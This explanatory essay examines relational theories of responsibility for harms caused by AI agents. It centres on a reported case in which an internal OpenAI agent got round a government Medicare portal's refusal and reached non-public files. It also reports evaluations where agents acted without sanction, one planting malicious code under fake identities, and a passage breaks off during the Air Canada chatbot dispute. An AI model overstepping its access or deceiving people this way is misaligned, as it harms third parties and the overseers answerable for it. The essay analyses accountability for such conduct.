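# Relational responsibility and meaningful human control over AI agents

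## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, without a person approving each step. For example, an agent asked to gather figures for a report might search the web, open files and run code, choosing each step based on the result of the last. When an agent harms somebody, several people and organisations have usually contributed, and often none of them chose the harmful act. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about who should answer for such harms. Relational theories of responsibility base the answer on what those parties owe to one another and to the people affected. Policy documents often use a second idea, meaningful human control, which roughly means that people keep enough influence over a system to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

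### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Researchers use the website to look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site is separate from the systems that hold individual claims and payments.

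The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. Most reports give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States.

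OpenAI learned of this only in August, while reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the matter public on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

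The harm was small. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contact with three other sites, including the Institute's, as entirely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the documents that came out in November. The government was bothered that the agent had found a way round the portal after the portal turned it away.

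### The parties behind an agent

In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says, "People set the goals and provision the means". The agent then works out how to reach those goals. On his account, much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left in its instructions. That is a useful way to look for responsible parties, because it was somebody's job to fill each blank.

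| Party | What it decides | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to train the model, which behaviour to reward, what to test | OpenAI |
| Tool maker | What the browser, code runner or database connection lets an agent do | No separate company figures in the press accounts |
| Deployer | What the agent can reach, what limits it runs under, how closely anyone monitors it | OpenAI, which ran the agent internally |
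| User | The task and its wording | OpenAI, whose evaluation supplied the research question |
| Overseer | Whether to approve, interrupt or review what the agent does | OpenAI's staff, who found the intrusion in a later review |
| Affected party | Usually nothing about the agent, though it may control its own defences | Services Australia and the public it serves |

The table leaves out the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. This is usually the user or the deployer, and in this case it was OpenAI again.

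The Medicare case is unusually simple because one company appears in nearly every row. Most commercial uses involve more companies. For example, a bank might take a model from one firm, connect it to tools from another and offer the result to its customers. Live Science also describes a case in which different organizations held different roles. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 cybersecurity evaluations, and in 10 of them agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the real world. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to win over its maintainer. The researchers had not asked for this, but by the institute's own account they had misconfigured some of the tasks so that the intended goal was hard or impossible to reach. The maintainer could presumably complain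 to the companies because their models kept going, and to the institute because its task had no legitimate solution.

Even in the simple case, the victim contributed to what happened, though this does not excuse the intrusion. Services Australia was running an outdated system, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. OpenAI's warning also sat for a day and a half in an inbox that few people watched.

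### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement about cases like this arises because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers before he left port. He says the storm was responsible for the wreck, but a court finds him criminally responsible. These are different claims, and someone can accept one while denying another. With AI agents, it helps to distinguish six senses of the word.

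Causal responsibility means only having contributed to the outcome. The agent, whoever connected it to the internet, and the ageing portal all have it. A storm can have it too, because causal responsibility has no direct moral implications.

Responsibility can also mean a duty that a party holds before anything has gone wrong. On 17 June, when there was nothing yet to blame anyone for, OpenAI already had a duty to keep its test agents out of other people's private files. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was complaining about a failure to meet this kind of duty when he asked Information Age how a company could give its agents internet access and have such "woeful oversight" of what they did.

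Answerability means being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify one's conduct. Australia could fairly ask OpenAI why four weeks passed between the entry in its records and the email, whether or not OpenAI had a good answer. Answerability differs from blame because a party with a perfect excuse still owes an explanation.

Blameworthiness is narrower, because a party is blameworthy only when it was at fault and is therefore a fitting target of blame. In the Medicare case, the late warning is the clearest candidate for blame, and OpenAI more or less conceded this. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that "our response here was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said the company had learned to inform people even when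 its information is partial, which suggests that it had been waiting until it knew more. He described the intrusion itself as accidental, but Walsh disagrees and thinks the company could easily have prevented it.

Political scientists use "accountability" to mean an actual arrangement, not only the moral standing to demand an explanation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines it as a relation in which an actor has to explain itself to a forum, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The Sydney hearing was such a forum, but not a very strong one, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear and Kwon went in his place. In November the government announced plans for a stronger forum, a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly (Information Age, *Australia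 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Legal liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. An example would be a fine on OpenAI for unauthorised access to restricted data, though one lawyer told Information Age that a prosecutor would find it very difficult to prove the necessary intention or knowledge.

### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the sense of responsibility that is hardest to establish when an AI agent acts, because philosophers have long attached two conditions to it. The control condition requires that a person had the right sort of influence over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to come of it. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for things they did under compulsion and for some of what they did in ignorance.

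Both conditions, knowledge and control, also apply to a person's earlier choices. A driver who never has his brakes checked can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know they had worn out. A drunk driver may have no real control of the car when it crashes, but people still blame him for an earlier choice that he did control.

In the Medicare case, this test gives different results for the late warning and the intrusion. OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion by 12 August, and the company could easily have emailed a warning. The company therefore meets both conditions for the late warning, though this doesn't settle who inside it decided to wait. But nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, and the company found out almost two months later. If anyone there is to blame for the intrusion, it must be for earlier choices, such as running an agent with reduced safeguards on the open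 internet without watching it closely, when they should have known what might follow.

One question is whether OpenAI should have known that this could happen. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that these models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". If so, it is not surprising that an agent would overcome the wrong one. But the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted OpenAI's review, came only in July, so OpenAI did not have that particular warning in June. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that nobody should be able to argue in future that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun is apt only if the person holding it has reason to think it might be loaded, and people disagree about how much reason OpenAI had in June.

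### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people routinely cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. With an ordinary machine, he reasoned, the manufacturer fixes the behaviour and describes it in a manual. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual, and the operator is responsible if they ignore it. This is fair because each of them can predict what the machine will do and so has some control over it. But the rules a learning machine follows change with experience after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer cannot foresee those rules, and often the operator cannot even inspect them (a neural network, for example, has no list of rules to read). Neither then has enough control to be justly blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a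 responsibility gap, where harm occurs and no one meets the usual conditions for being morally responsible for it.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be responsible for the war crime. The programmers are poor candidates if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, and in any case a truly autonomous system will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the weapon into action but did not pick the target, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice. That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held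 that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Neither argument fits current agents perfectly. Matthias's mechanism, learning after release, is mostly absent because large language models generally do not retrain themselves in the middle of a task. But his argument requires only unpredictability, and agents are unpredictable because they plan as they go, based on what they encounter. Sparrow assumed a degree of independence in his weapon for the sake of argument, and OpenAI's agent probably had nothing like it.

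### Many hands

The responsibility gap is easy to confuse with what Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures that involved programmers, engineers and managers, among others.

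The problem of many hands can arise without a learning machine. In such a case, people did have control and knowledge, but in small pieces spread over one large organisation or several. In a responsibility gap, even all the pieces together are not enough to hold anyone responsible. One rough test is to imagine a complete record of who did what and who knew what. With many hands, the record will often show enough to apportion fault, though sometimes each contribution really was too slight or too innocent to deserve blame. With a gap in Matthias's sense, the record would show that everyone acted reasonably and that the machine did something none of them could have foreseen.

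The Medicare case clearly has the first problem. Someone allowed internet access, someone set the level of safeguards, and someone decided how much monitoring a test run should get, and these may well have been different people. Whether the case also has the second problem depends on the earlier question of what they should have expected.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017), in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*, likewise think that everyday moral concepts are robust enough. The answer depends largely on how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be at fault for it. The owner of a bad-tempered dog is to blame for letting it run loose, even though they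 cannot predict whom it will bite or when. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, then a developer that expects its agents to push past obstacles is not excused by failing to foresee this particular incident at the portal, and many supposed gaps disappear.

It may not be possible to close every responsibility gap. A deployer might take every reasonable precaution and its agent might still harm someone. Sceptics can say that this is an accident and that nobody has to be at fault for an accident. People who believe in the gap find this hard to accept when the agent met a refusal and worked around it, because the same act by a human would clearly be wrong, and the person harmed will want somebody to answer for it.

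## What does it mean to call responsibility relational?

Someone who wants an answer after an agent has caused harm needs to know whom to ask, what to ask about and whether the other side has to reply. Relational theories of responsibility start from these questions. But "relational" is a loose word, and people who write about AI use it for at least four claims:

- A statement that someone is responsible is incomplete until it specifies for what, to whom and under what norm.
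- People who act owe an answer to the particular people their actions affect.
- Responsibility extends over a whole network of people and things.
- Responsibility depends on a social practice of demanding and giving answers.

Hardly anyone denies that statements about responsibility have these missing parts. The other claims are more controversial, and some writers who accept one of them see little value in the others.

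### As what, for what and to whom

Responsibility is relational, a bit like debt. A debtor owes a sum to a lender under some agreement, and a responsible person answers for something to someone. The legal philosopher Antony Duff built an account of criminal responsibility on this idea in *Who Is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), and his book *Answering for Crime* (2007) also includes the role in which a person answers. In that version, A is responsible for X, to B, as the holder of some role. For example, a teacher answers for her marking, as a teacher, to her pupils and her head teacher. She doesn't have to defend her marking to a stranger, or her weekend plans to the head teacher.

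A person's role limits what they have to answer for. Duff holds that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their examples are a driver, who has to guard against collisions, and a surgeon, who has to guard against harm from the operation. If the patient slips in the hospital car park, the surgeon may have contributed by choosing the date, but doesn't have to answer for the fall because keeping the car park safe was not part of the surgeon's role.

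In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) divide the relation into five parts: a bearer, an object, an authority, an addressee and a norm. In their example, a thief (the bearer) is responsible for a theft (the object) to a judge (the authority), towards the owner of the stolen book (the addressee), under the criminal code (the norm). This splits Duff's "to whom" between the judge, who can question and sentence the thief, and the owner, whose loss is the reason for judging the thief. Coeckelbergh and Loh think theorists have neglected the addressee more than any other part.

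The Medicare intrusion can be set out in the same way, with Duff's roles added to the first column.

| Party and role | For what | To whom | Towards whom | Under what norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as developer | Training a model that worked its way round a refusal | The parliamentary inquiry | Operators of public websites | Look for foreseeable dangers before outsiders meet them |
| OpenAI as deployer | Giving the agent internet access with reduced safeguards | The inquiry, or a court if a prosecutor brought charges | Services Australia and the public it serves | Keep test agents out of other people's restricted files; the law on unauthorised access |
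| OpenAI's evaluation staff as users | The research question and its wording | Their managers | Anyone the task might affect | Take ordinary care in setting a task |
| OpenAI's staff as overseers | Finding the intrusion almost two months late, and the four weeks that passed before the warning | Their managers and, through the company, the inquiry | Services Australia | Watch what you run, and warn people promptly |
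| Services Australia as operator of the portal | An outdated system and an inbox that few people watched | The responsible minister and parliament | The public and the researchers who use the portal | A public body's duty to protect the data it holds |

OpenAI or its staff fill four of the five rows, and a good answer in one row doesn't settle the others. For example, showing that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion would help OpenAI as a developer, but it would still have to explain the late warning. Services Australia is both a bearer and an addressee. It answers to the Australian public for the state of its portal, which is no concern of OpenAI's. Because the two have different things to answer for, Services Australia's failings are not a reason to ask less of OpenAI, although people sometimes treat a victim's failings that way.

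Services Australia never appears in the "to whom" column. It could write to OpenAI with questions, but the formal questioning took place in parliament. The norms in the last column are also vague, apart from the law on unauthorised access. The government's plan for a regulator that can penalise slow reporting would turn the moral expectation of a prompt warning into an enforceable rule.

This suggests that responsibility can fail in another way besides the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Even when the bearer is obvious, there may be no authority to question them or no agreed norm to judge them by. Coeckelbergh and Loh think the traditional concept of responsibility can't handle such cases, because it requires every place to be filled before anyone can properly ascribe responsibility. That seems too strong. A castaway who steals another castaway's food is responsible for the theft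 even though the island has no court. Coeckelbergh and Loh's own account allows for private authorities as well as official ones, so the castaway who went hungry could presumably serve as the authority.

A list of places does not determine how to fill them. It is equally compatible with the view that OpenAI answers only to its shareholders and the view that it answers to everyone its agents affect. Coeckelbergh and Loh call this kind of relationality "weak" because many ordinary words have it. "Theft", for instance, requires a thief and something stolen.

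### Owing an answer to the people affected

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) that the people affected by an AI-assisted action have their own claim to an explanation. The usual reason for wanting AI systems to be explainable is that people who don't understand their instrument don't fully know what they are doing, and so have trouble meeting the knowledge condition for responsibility. Coeckelbergh accepts this reason but thinks it covers only one side of the relation. On the other side is the person affected by the action, whom he calls the responsibility patient. This person can reasonably ask why it was done to them, and whoever acted with the help of AI has to be able to answer.

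One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a judge who relies on a program's estimate of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. If the judge has no idea how the program reached its estimate, both reasons for explainability apply, because he doesn't fully know what he is doing and can't explain the decision to the prisoner. A judge who understands the program perfectly but refuses to tell the prisoner anything meets the knowledge condition, yet the prisoner still has grounds for complaint. Coeckelbergh's argument therefore adds something to the older case for explainability.

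Treating responsibility as relational also changes what a good explanation is. A technical readout from the system is useful only insofar as it helps a person give an answer. Coeckelbergh doesn't ask for the whole causal chain, because people expect one another only to pick out what matters to the person asking. He therefore recommends finding out from the people who want an explanation what they want to know. If they can't ask for themselves, others can ask on their behalf. Where a system acts too fast for anyone to ask why in time, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to automate to that degree at all.

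The argument's weak point is the step from being affected by an action to being entitled to reasons for it. Coeckelbergh supports this step by appealing to respect for people as autonomous and social beings, but people affect one another all the time without owing reasons. A café owner who loses customers to a better café across the road is affected, but isn't entitled to an explanation from the rival. So the argument needs an account of who is entitled to ask for reasons.

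Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defines the entitlement more exactly. He draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who in the 1910s sorted what lawyers call "rights" into pairs. One pair is a claim and a duty. If a lender has a claim to repayment, the borrower has a duty to repay. Another pair is a power and a liability. A power is the ability to change someone else's legal position by one's own decision, and a liability, in Hohfeld's sense, is exposure to such a change, not an obligation to pay compensation. For example, an eligible citizen has no duty to attend jury service until the court summons them, but the court can create that duty by issuing a summons.

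Answerability works in the same way on Kiener's analysis, as Baum and colleagues present it:

1. B holds a power to demand that A justify X.
2. A is therefore exposed to that demand, although A doesn't have to do anything yet.
3. When B makes the demand, A comes under a duty to respond, and B gains a claim to the response.
4. A person without standing has no such power. A is immune to their demand, in Hohfeld's terms, and may ignore it.

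Calling responsibility relational separates the question of who may demand an answer from whether there is a good one. Baum and colleagues use the example of a professor whose AI secretary has been turning down a student's requests for supervision. The student can demand an answer even if the professor cannot reconstruct what the agent was weighing up. The professor might argue that the refusals were right, offer an excuse, deny that the agent caused the problem, or say that this sort of harm was never hers to guard against. If none of these replies is available, she can acknowledge what happened and apologise.

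OpenAI has used several of these replies. It partly denied the harm, excused the intrusion as accidental, and mostly just acknowledged the failure to warn sooner.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), distinguishes answerability from explainability. An answer can be as short as "I did my best, and what went wrong was beyond my control", if that's true. It gives the harmed person recognition that something happened between the two of them, and some assurance that the other side took care. Kiener also thinks the right to ask partly corrects the imbalance created when all the harm falls on one side. Coeckelbergh wants more detail, and he seems right to in the Medicare case. An affected government can't do much with an assurance that OpenAI took care if it doesn't know what the agent did or how.

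Kiener's analysis is also hard to reconcile with the late warning. Until somebody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email, the agency didn't know there was anything to ask about. If a duty to answer begins only when someone makes a demand, OpenAI had no such duty to the agency during the weeks for which people have criticised it most. Baum and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they say that affected parties need access to a record of what the agent did before they can use their power. But this means that OpenAI had a separate duty to tell Services Australia, which can't come from a demand nobody could make.

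Baum and colleagues give standing to the people whose interests the agent's instructions and limits were supposed to protect. They base it on the duties that come with the deployer's role, because otherwise people whom a careless deployer never considered would have no standing. OpenAI, for example, may never have thought about Services Australia when it set up its evaluation. The café owner has no standing, because a rival café has no duty to protect the owner from competition. Services Australia does have standing, because anyone who runs an agent on the open internet has a duty to keep it out of other people's restricted files.

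Coeckelbergh and Loh also explore a more radical version, which they call "strong" relationality and take from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. He thought that responsibility begins when another person confronts me and needs a response, before I have reasoned about rules or agreed to anything. On this view, the immediate answer to "Who is responsible?" is "I am". This attitude is attractive in someone who comes across an injured person. It's less useful in a company, where hundreds of employees could each say "I am", or each assume that a colleague will say it. Coeckelbergh and Loh admit that an ethics of face-to-face encounters doesn't easily extend to collective and global problems.

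### A network of people and machines

Other writers use "relational" to mean that responsibility extends over everything that produced the outcome. In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues develop this idea for systems that combine people with AI, and argue that standard theories don't fit such systems. Individuals who fairly deserve blame are hard to identify, and collective responsibility usually requires members to see themselves as a group, intend the outcome as a group and all contribute to it. But the people who train, connect and use an AI agent often don't see themselves as a group, and its behaviour may come from interactions that none of them could have predicted from their own part in the system.

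The relational account of responsibility puts less weight on blame and more on what people owe one another from now on. On this account, P is responsible to Q for X in the backward-looking sense if it's fitting for Q to hold P responsible for X. P is responsible to Q for X in the forward-looking sense if P owes it to Q to see to it that X. P and Q may partly constitute each other, and may sometimes even be the same. For instance, a user whose corrections shape an agent is part of the system and is also one of the people it affects.

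Lyreskog and colleagues favour the forward-looking sense because they think it does more than praise and blame to build good relationships, and because people usually analyse systems to improve them. The second reason isn't very convincing to someone who has been harmed, who may have a different purpose. Forward-looking questions are worth asking in the Medicare case, because OpenAI owes it to the operators of public websites to watch its test agents more closely, and Services Australia owes the public a safer portal. But the Australian government also wanted to know why it had to wait four weeks for a warning, and a plan for doing better doesn't explain that delay.

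The 2026 article *From Assistants to Agents* offers a more practical version, called human–AI co-agency. *Behind the Paper*, its author's account of how the article came about, lists four things to examine in any arrangement: how much initiative the AI system has, how far its decisions reach, how people oversee it and how the arrangement assigns responsibility. In June, OpenAI's agent had enough initiative to search one place after another for data and enough reach to get into a government portal, and the review that caught it came weeks later. The Medicare case fits the author's concern quite well, which is that accountability can weaken even while people remain involved, because nobody is sure any longer where one role ends and the next begins.

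Coeckelbergh finds it less helpful to describe responsibility as distributed. He agrees that AI involves "many things" as well as many hands, and mentions the suggestion that a faulty sensor contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018. But saying that responsibility is distributed leaves open how to distribute it. Some contributors matter more than others, and some have an interest in misdescribing what they did.

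The sensor example also shows that the claim about networks can mean two things. It can mean that a network is a map investigators use to find the people who designed, fitted and maintained the sensor, who then answer for their work. This is sensible, and most theorists could accept it. The claim can also mean that the network itself is responsible. Some approaches seem to name only "the system" and no responsible person, as Coeckelbergh and Loh point out, and a grieving family then has nobody to talk to.

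### A practice of asking and answering

In a 2005 article quoted by Coeckelbergh and Loh, Duff says that to be responsible is to be held responsible by someone "within a social practice". This could mean only that people express responsibility through customs such as trials and apologies or, more strongly, that responsibility would not exist without such customs.

The stronger idea was already around in the 1990s. Lyreskog and colleagues borrow from *Relational Responsibility* (1999) by Sheila McNamee and Kenneth Gergen, who treated responsibility as a way of sustaining the relationships that produce shared meanings and, through them, moralities. In *Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (2023), Hatherall, Kekulluoglu and colleagues wrote about cultivating a "moral ecology" for autonomous systems. Two members of that team, the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillman Vierkant, published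 a fuller argument in *Find the Gap* (2024).

Vallor and Vierkant cite research in cognitive science suggesting that people often have a poor grasp of why they act as they do, and less control in the moment than they imagine. People hold one another responsible anyway, so Vallor and Vierkant argue that a lack of knowledge and control can't be what makes AI a special problem. They draw on philosophers who explain responsibility by its purpose, which is that asking people to answer for their conduct makes them better at responding to reasons. For example, parents ask a small child why she hit her brother long before she can give a decent reply, and being asked is part of how she learns to think of a reason before she acts. Vallor and Vierkant still see a responsibility gap with AI, but they attribute it to an imbalance of vulnerability, since the people an AI system affects can be hurt and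 the system can't.

If they are right, a hearing like the one in Sydney is worthwhile even when nobody learns much from it, because it trains the company to expect questions. Jason Kwon's statement that OpenAI had learned to inform people earlier fits this theory, but it is thin evidence, because any executive facing a parliamentary inquiry has an incentive to say the company has learned its lesson. An early warning from OpenAI the next time something goes wrong would be better evidence.

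Political scientists study the institutional side of such practices as accountability, which Bovens describes as a relation between an actor and a forum. Kiener's answerability has a similar structure but differs in two ways. First, a forum usually has to actually exist, with members and procedures, while someone can have the moral power to demand an answer even if no institution has ever listened to them. Second, a forum needn't include the people affected. In Coeckelbergh and Loh's example, the forum corresponds to the judge, and the owner of the book may only be watching the trial.

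*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by A. Feder Cooper, Helen Nissenbaum and others, combines Bovens's definition with the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified in 1996. These are the problem of many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. A regulator can use the definition to decide what to set up, but the barriers are reasons to expect that it will work badly. For example, calling an intrusion accidental can obstruct accountability much as calling bugs inevitable did, if the forum accepts the word and stops asking questions.

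### Does one claim commit you to the others?

Anyone who thinks that OpenAI owes Services Australia an answer for the intrusion has already identified who is responsible, to whom and for what, and presumably has some norm in mind. So the view that people owe answers to those they affect more or less includes the point that a claim of responsibility is incomplete without these four elements. The exception is Levinas, who holds that the other person's appeal comes before any norm.

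The reverse doesn't hold. A strict believer in military discipline might fill in every place and still think that soldiers answer only to their superiors, under military law, and owe civilians nothing. Such an army would also have a well-developed practice of demanding and giving answers, even though nobody in it answered to those below them. So a person can believe such practices are important without believing that anyone must answer to the people at the bottom.

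People can also owe others answers without being part of a network. Coeckelbergh mentions proposals to spread responsibility over humans and machines but expressly declines to follow them, because he assumes that only humans can be responsible. His argument works just as well for one doctor and one patient. Baum and colleagues hold that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, which conflicts with dividing responsibility into shares. Conversely, a safety engineer can trace a failure through many components and teams to prevent the next one, without thinking that any of those teams owes anyone an explanation. Lyreskog and colleagues do include the person who is owed an answer in their definitions, but they could have described a complex system without doing so.

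The strongest version of the claim about practices conflicts with the idea that answers are owed to the people affected. Slaveholders owed the people they enslaved an answer, even though the law and custom of the time gave those people no power to demand one. If responsibility existed only where a practice recognised it, this would be false. The same problem could arise for someone harmed by an AI agent in a country where no court or regulator has power over the company that ran it. Those who want to protect such people should prefer the modest version, on which people learn to answer through practices, and practices make their answers effective but don't determine who is owed one.

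### The moral standing of AI is a separate question

"Relational" is also the name of a theory about whether AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration. The theory is easy to confuse with relational responsibility, partly because Coeckelbergh has written about both. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) oppose what they call the properties approach, in which people first establish that a being has some property that is enough for moral status, such as the ability to feel, and then conclude that it has that status. They think people instead respond first to an animal or a robot within a relationship, and only afterwards find the properties that seem to justify their response.

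Some critics object that this view makes moral standing relative to whatever a society happens to do. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that standing becomes a stable social fact within a community, so it isn't up to individuals. This doesn't help a being that a stable community has excluded, which is the same problem the slaveholders posed for the strongest claim about practices. Other critics say that the view implicitly relies on properties, because how people relate to something depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that properties still matter, but only as they appear to people who are already in a relationship with the being.

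The four claims about responsibility don't depend on this theory. Coeckelbergh assumes that AI systems can't be responsible when he argues that people owe answers to those affected, and his argument doesn't require anyone to care about AI systems for their own sake. Someone who believed that OpenAI's agent had moral standing would have a reason to add it to the "towards whom" column, as another party OpenAI had to treat properly, but OpenAI would still have to answer to Australia for the intrusion.

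## Why not hold only the AI model, or only one person, responsible?

Nobody told OpenAI's agent to get around the Medicare portal, so one simple answer is to hold the agent responsible. Another is to name one person in advance and hold them responsible for whatever the agent does. With either answer, Services Australia would not have to work out what each of several parties owes it.

### The comparison with companies

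People already hold companies responsible, even though companies aren't human beings. A court can fine a company for breaking a promise even if no single employee decided to do wrong. The philosopher Christian List builds on this in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In earlier work with Philip Pettit, he set three conditions for holding a group responsible: it faces a choice that matters morally, it can understand and judge the options, and it has the control to choose between them. None of these conditions requires a human body or consciousness, so List argues that an AI system could in principle meet them.

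OpenAI's agent arguably met the first condition, because it could have accepted the portal's refusal but didn't. The second is harder to assess. Current language models can explain fluently why people shouldn't break into restricted files, but philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to moral judgement. The agent went ahead anyway, but this doesn't show that it lacked moral judgement, because people sometimes do what they know is wrong. As for control, the agent chose its own steps, but OpenAI's training shaped those choices.

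List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party.

Comparing an AI system to a company gives less support for blaming only the AI than it might seem to. A company has people who can speak for it, pay out of its funds and change how it works, and they can still be held responsible when the company is. For example, a court can convict both a company and its director of the same fraud. The comparison therefore supports holding the AI system responsible in addition to its developer.

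### Legal personhood as a practical tool

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems, and they set aside the question of what an AI system really is. They think a society can confer these rights and responsibilities separately, for instance by making an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

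Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country, hidden behind several shell companies, so courts allow an injured party to sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if nobody pays the claim, sell it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there is no owner to sue, but a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent would need a stable identity that people could look up, such as an entry in a register.

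This is a sensible proposal for agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can find. It's less useful for the Medicare case, since OpenAI is easy to find. Seizing an agent may also achieve less than arresting a ship, because a shipowner has only one of each ship and usually wants it back, while an agent's operator may have another copy running an hour later. Arresting a ship puts pressure on its owner, who bears the loss. Giving an agent its own money could help victims in the same way, but whoever set up the agent would decide how much money it had. If the law limited victims to that fund, a company could assign its riskiest work to an AI "person" with almost no money.

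### What the harmed party needs

On the relational view, being responsible involves giving somebody an answer. Services Australia could have asked OpenAI's model for an explanation and received one, along with an apology. But the explanation might not have matched what actually caused the behaviour, and the apology wouldn't have committed anyone to anything. The agent's run had ended weeks before anybody noticed the intrusion. A promise from the model to do better would have mattered only if OpenAI then changed the training, the safeguards or the monitoring.

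Sanctions raise a similar problem. Sparrow objected that machines can't suffer, so nobody can punish them. List could reply that fines work on companies, which can't suffer either. But fines work because the people who run companies want to keep the money and so change what the company does. Retraining or withdrawing a model may well protect the public, but it is closer to recalling a faulty car than to punishing anyone. Sparrow's objection would be weaker against a future system that understood a sanction and changed its conduct to avoid another.

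Someone also has to repair the damage. AI systems don't own property under current law, so the money has to come from a person or a company. Leibo and colleagues' proposal could fix this by giving an agent funds of its own. But companies would still be tempted to use the AI's responsibility as a reason to deny their own.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian dispute over a plane ticket illustrates this temptation. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months trying to get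 the money. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

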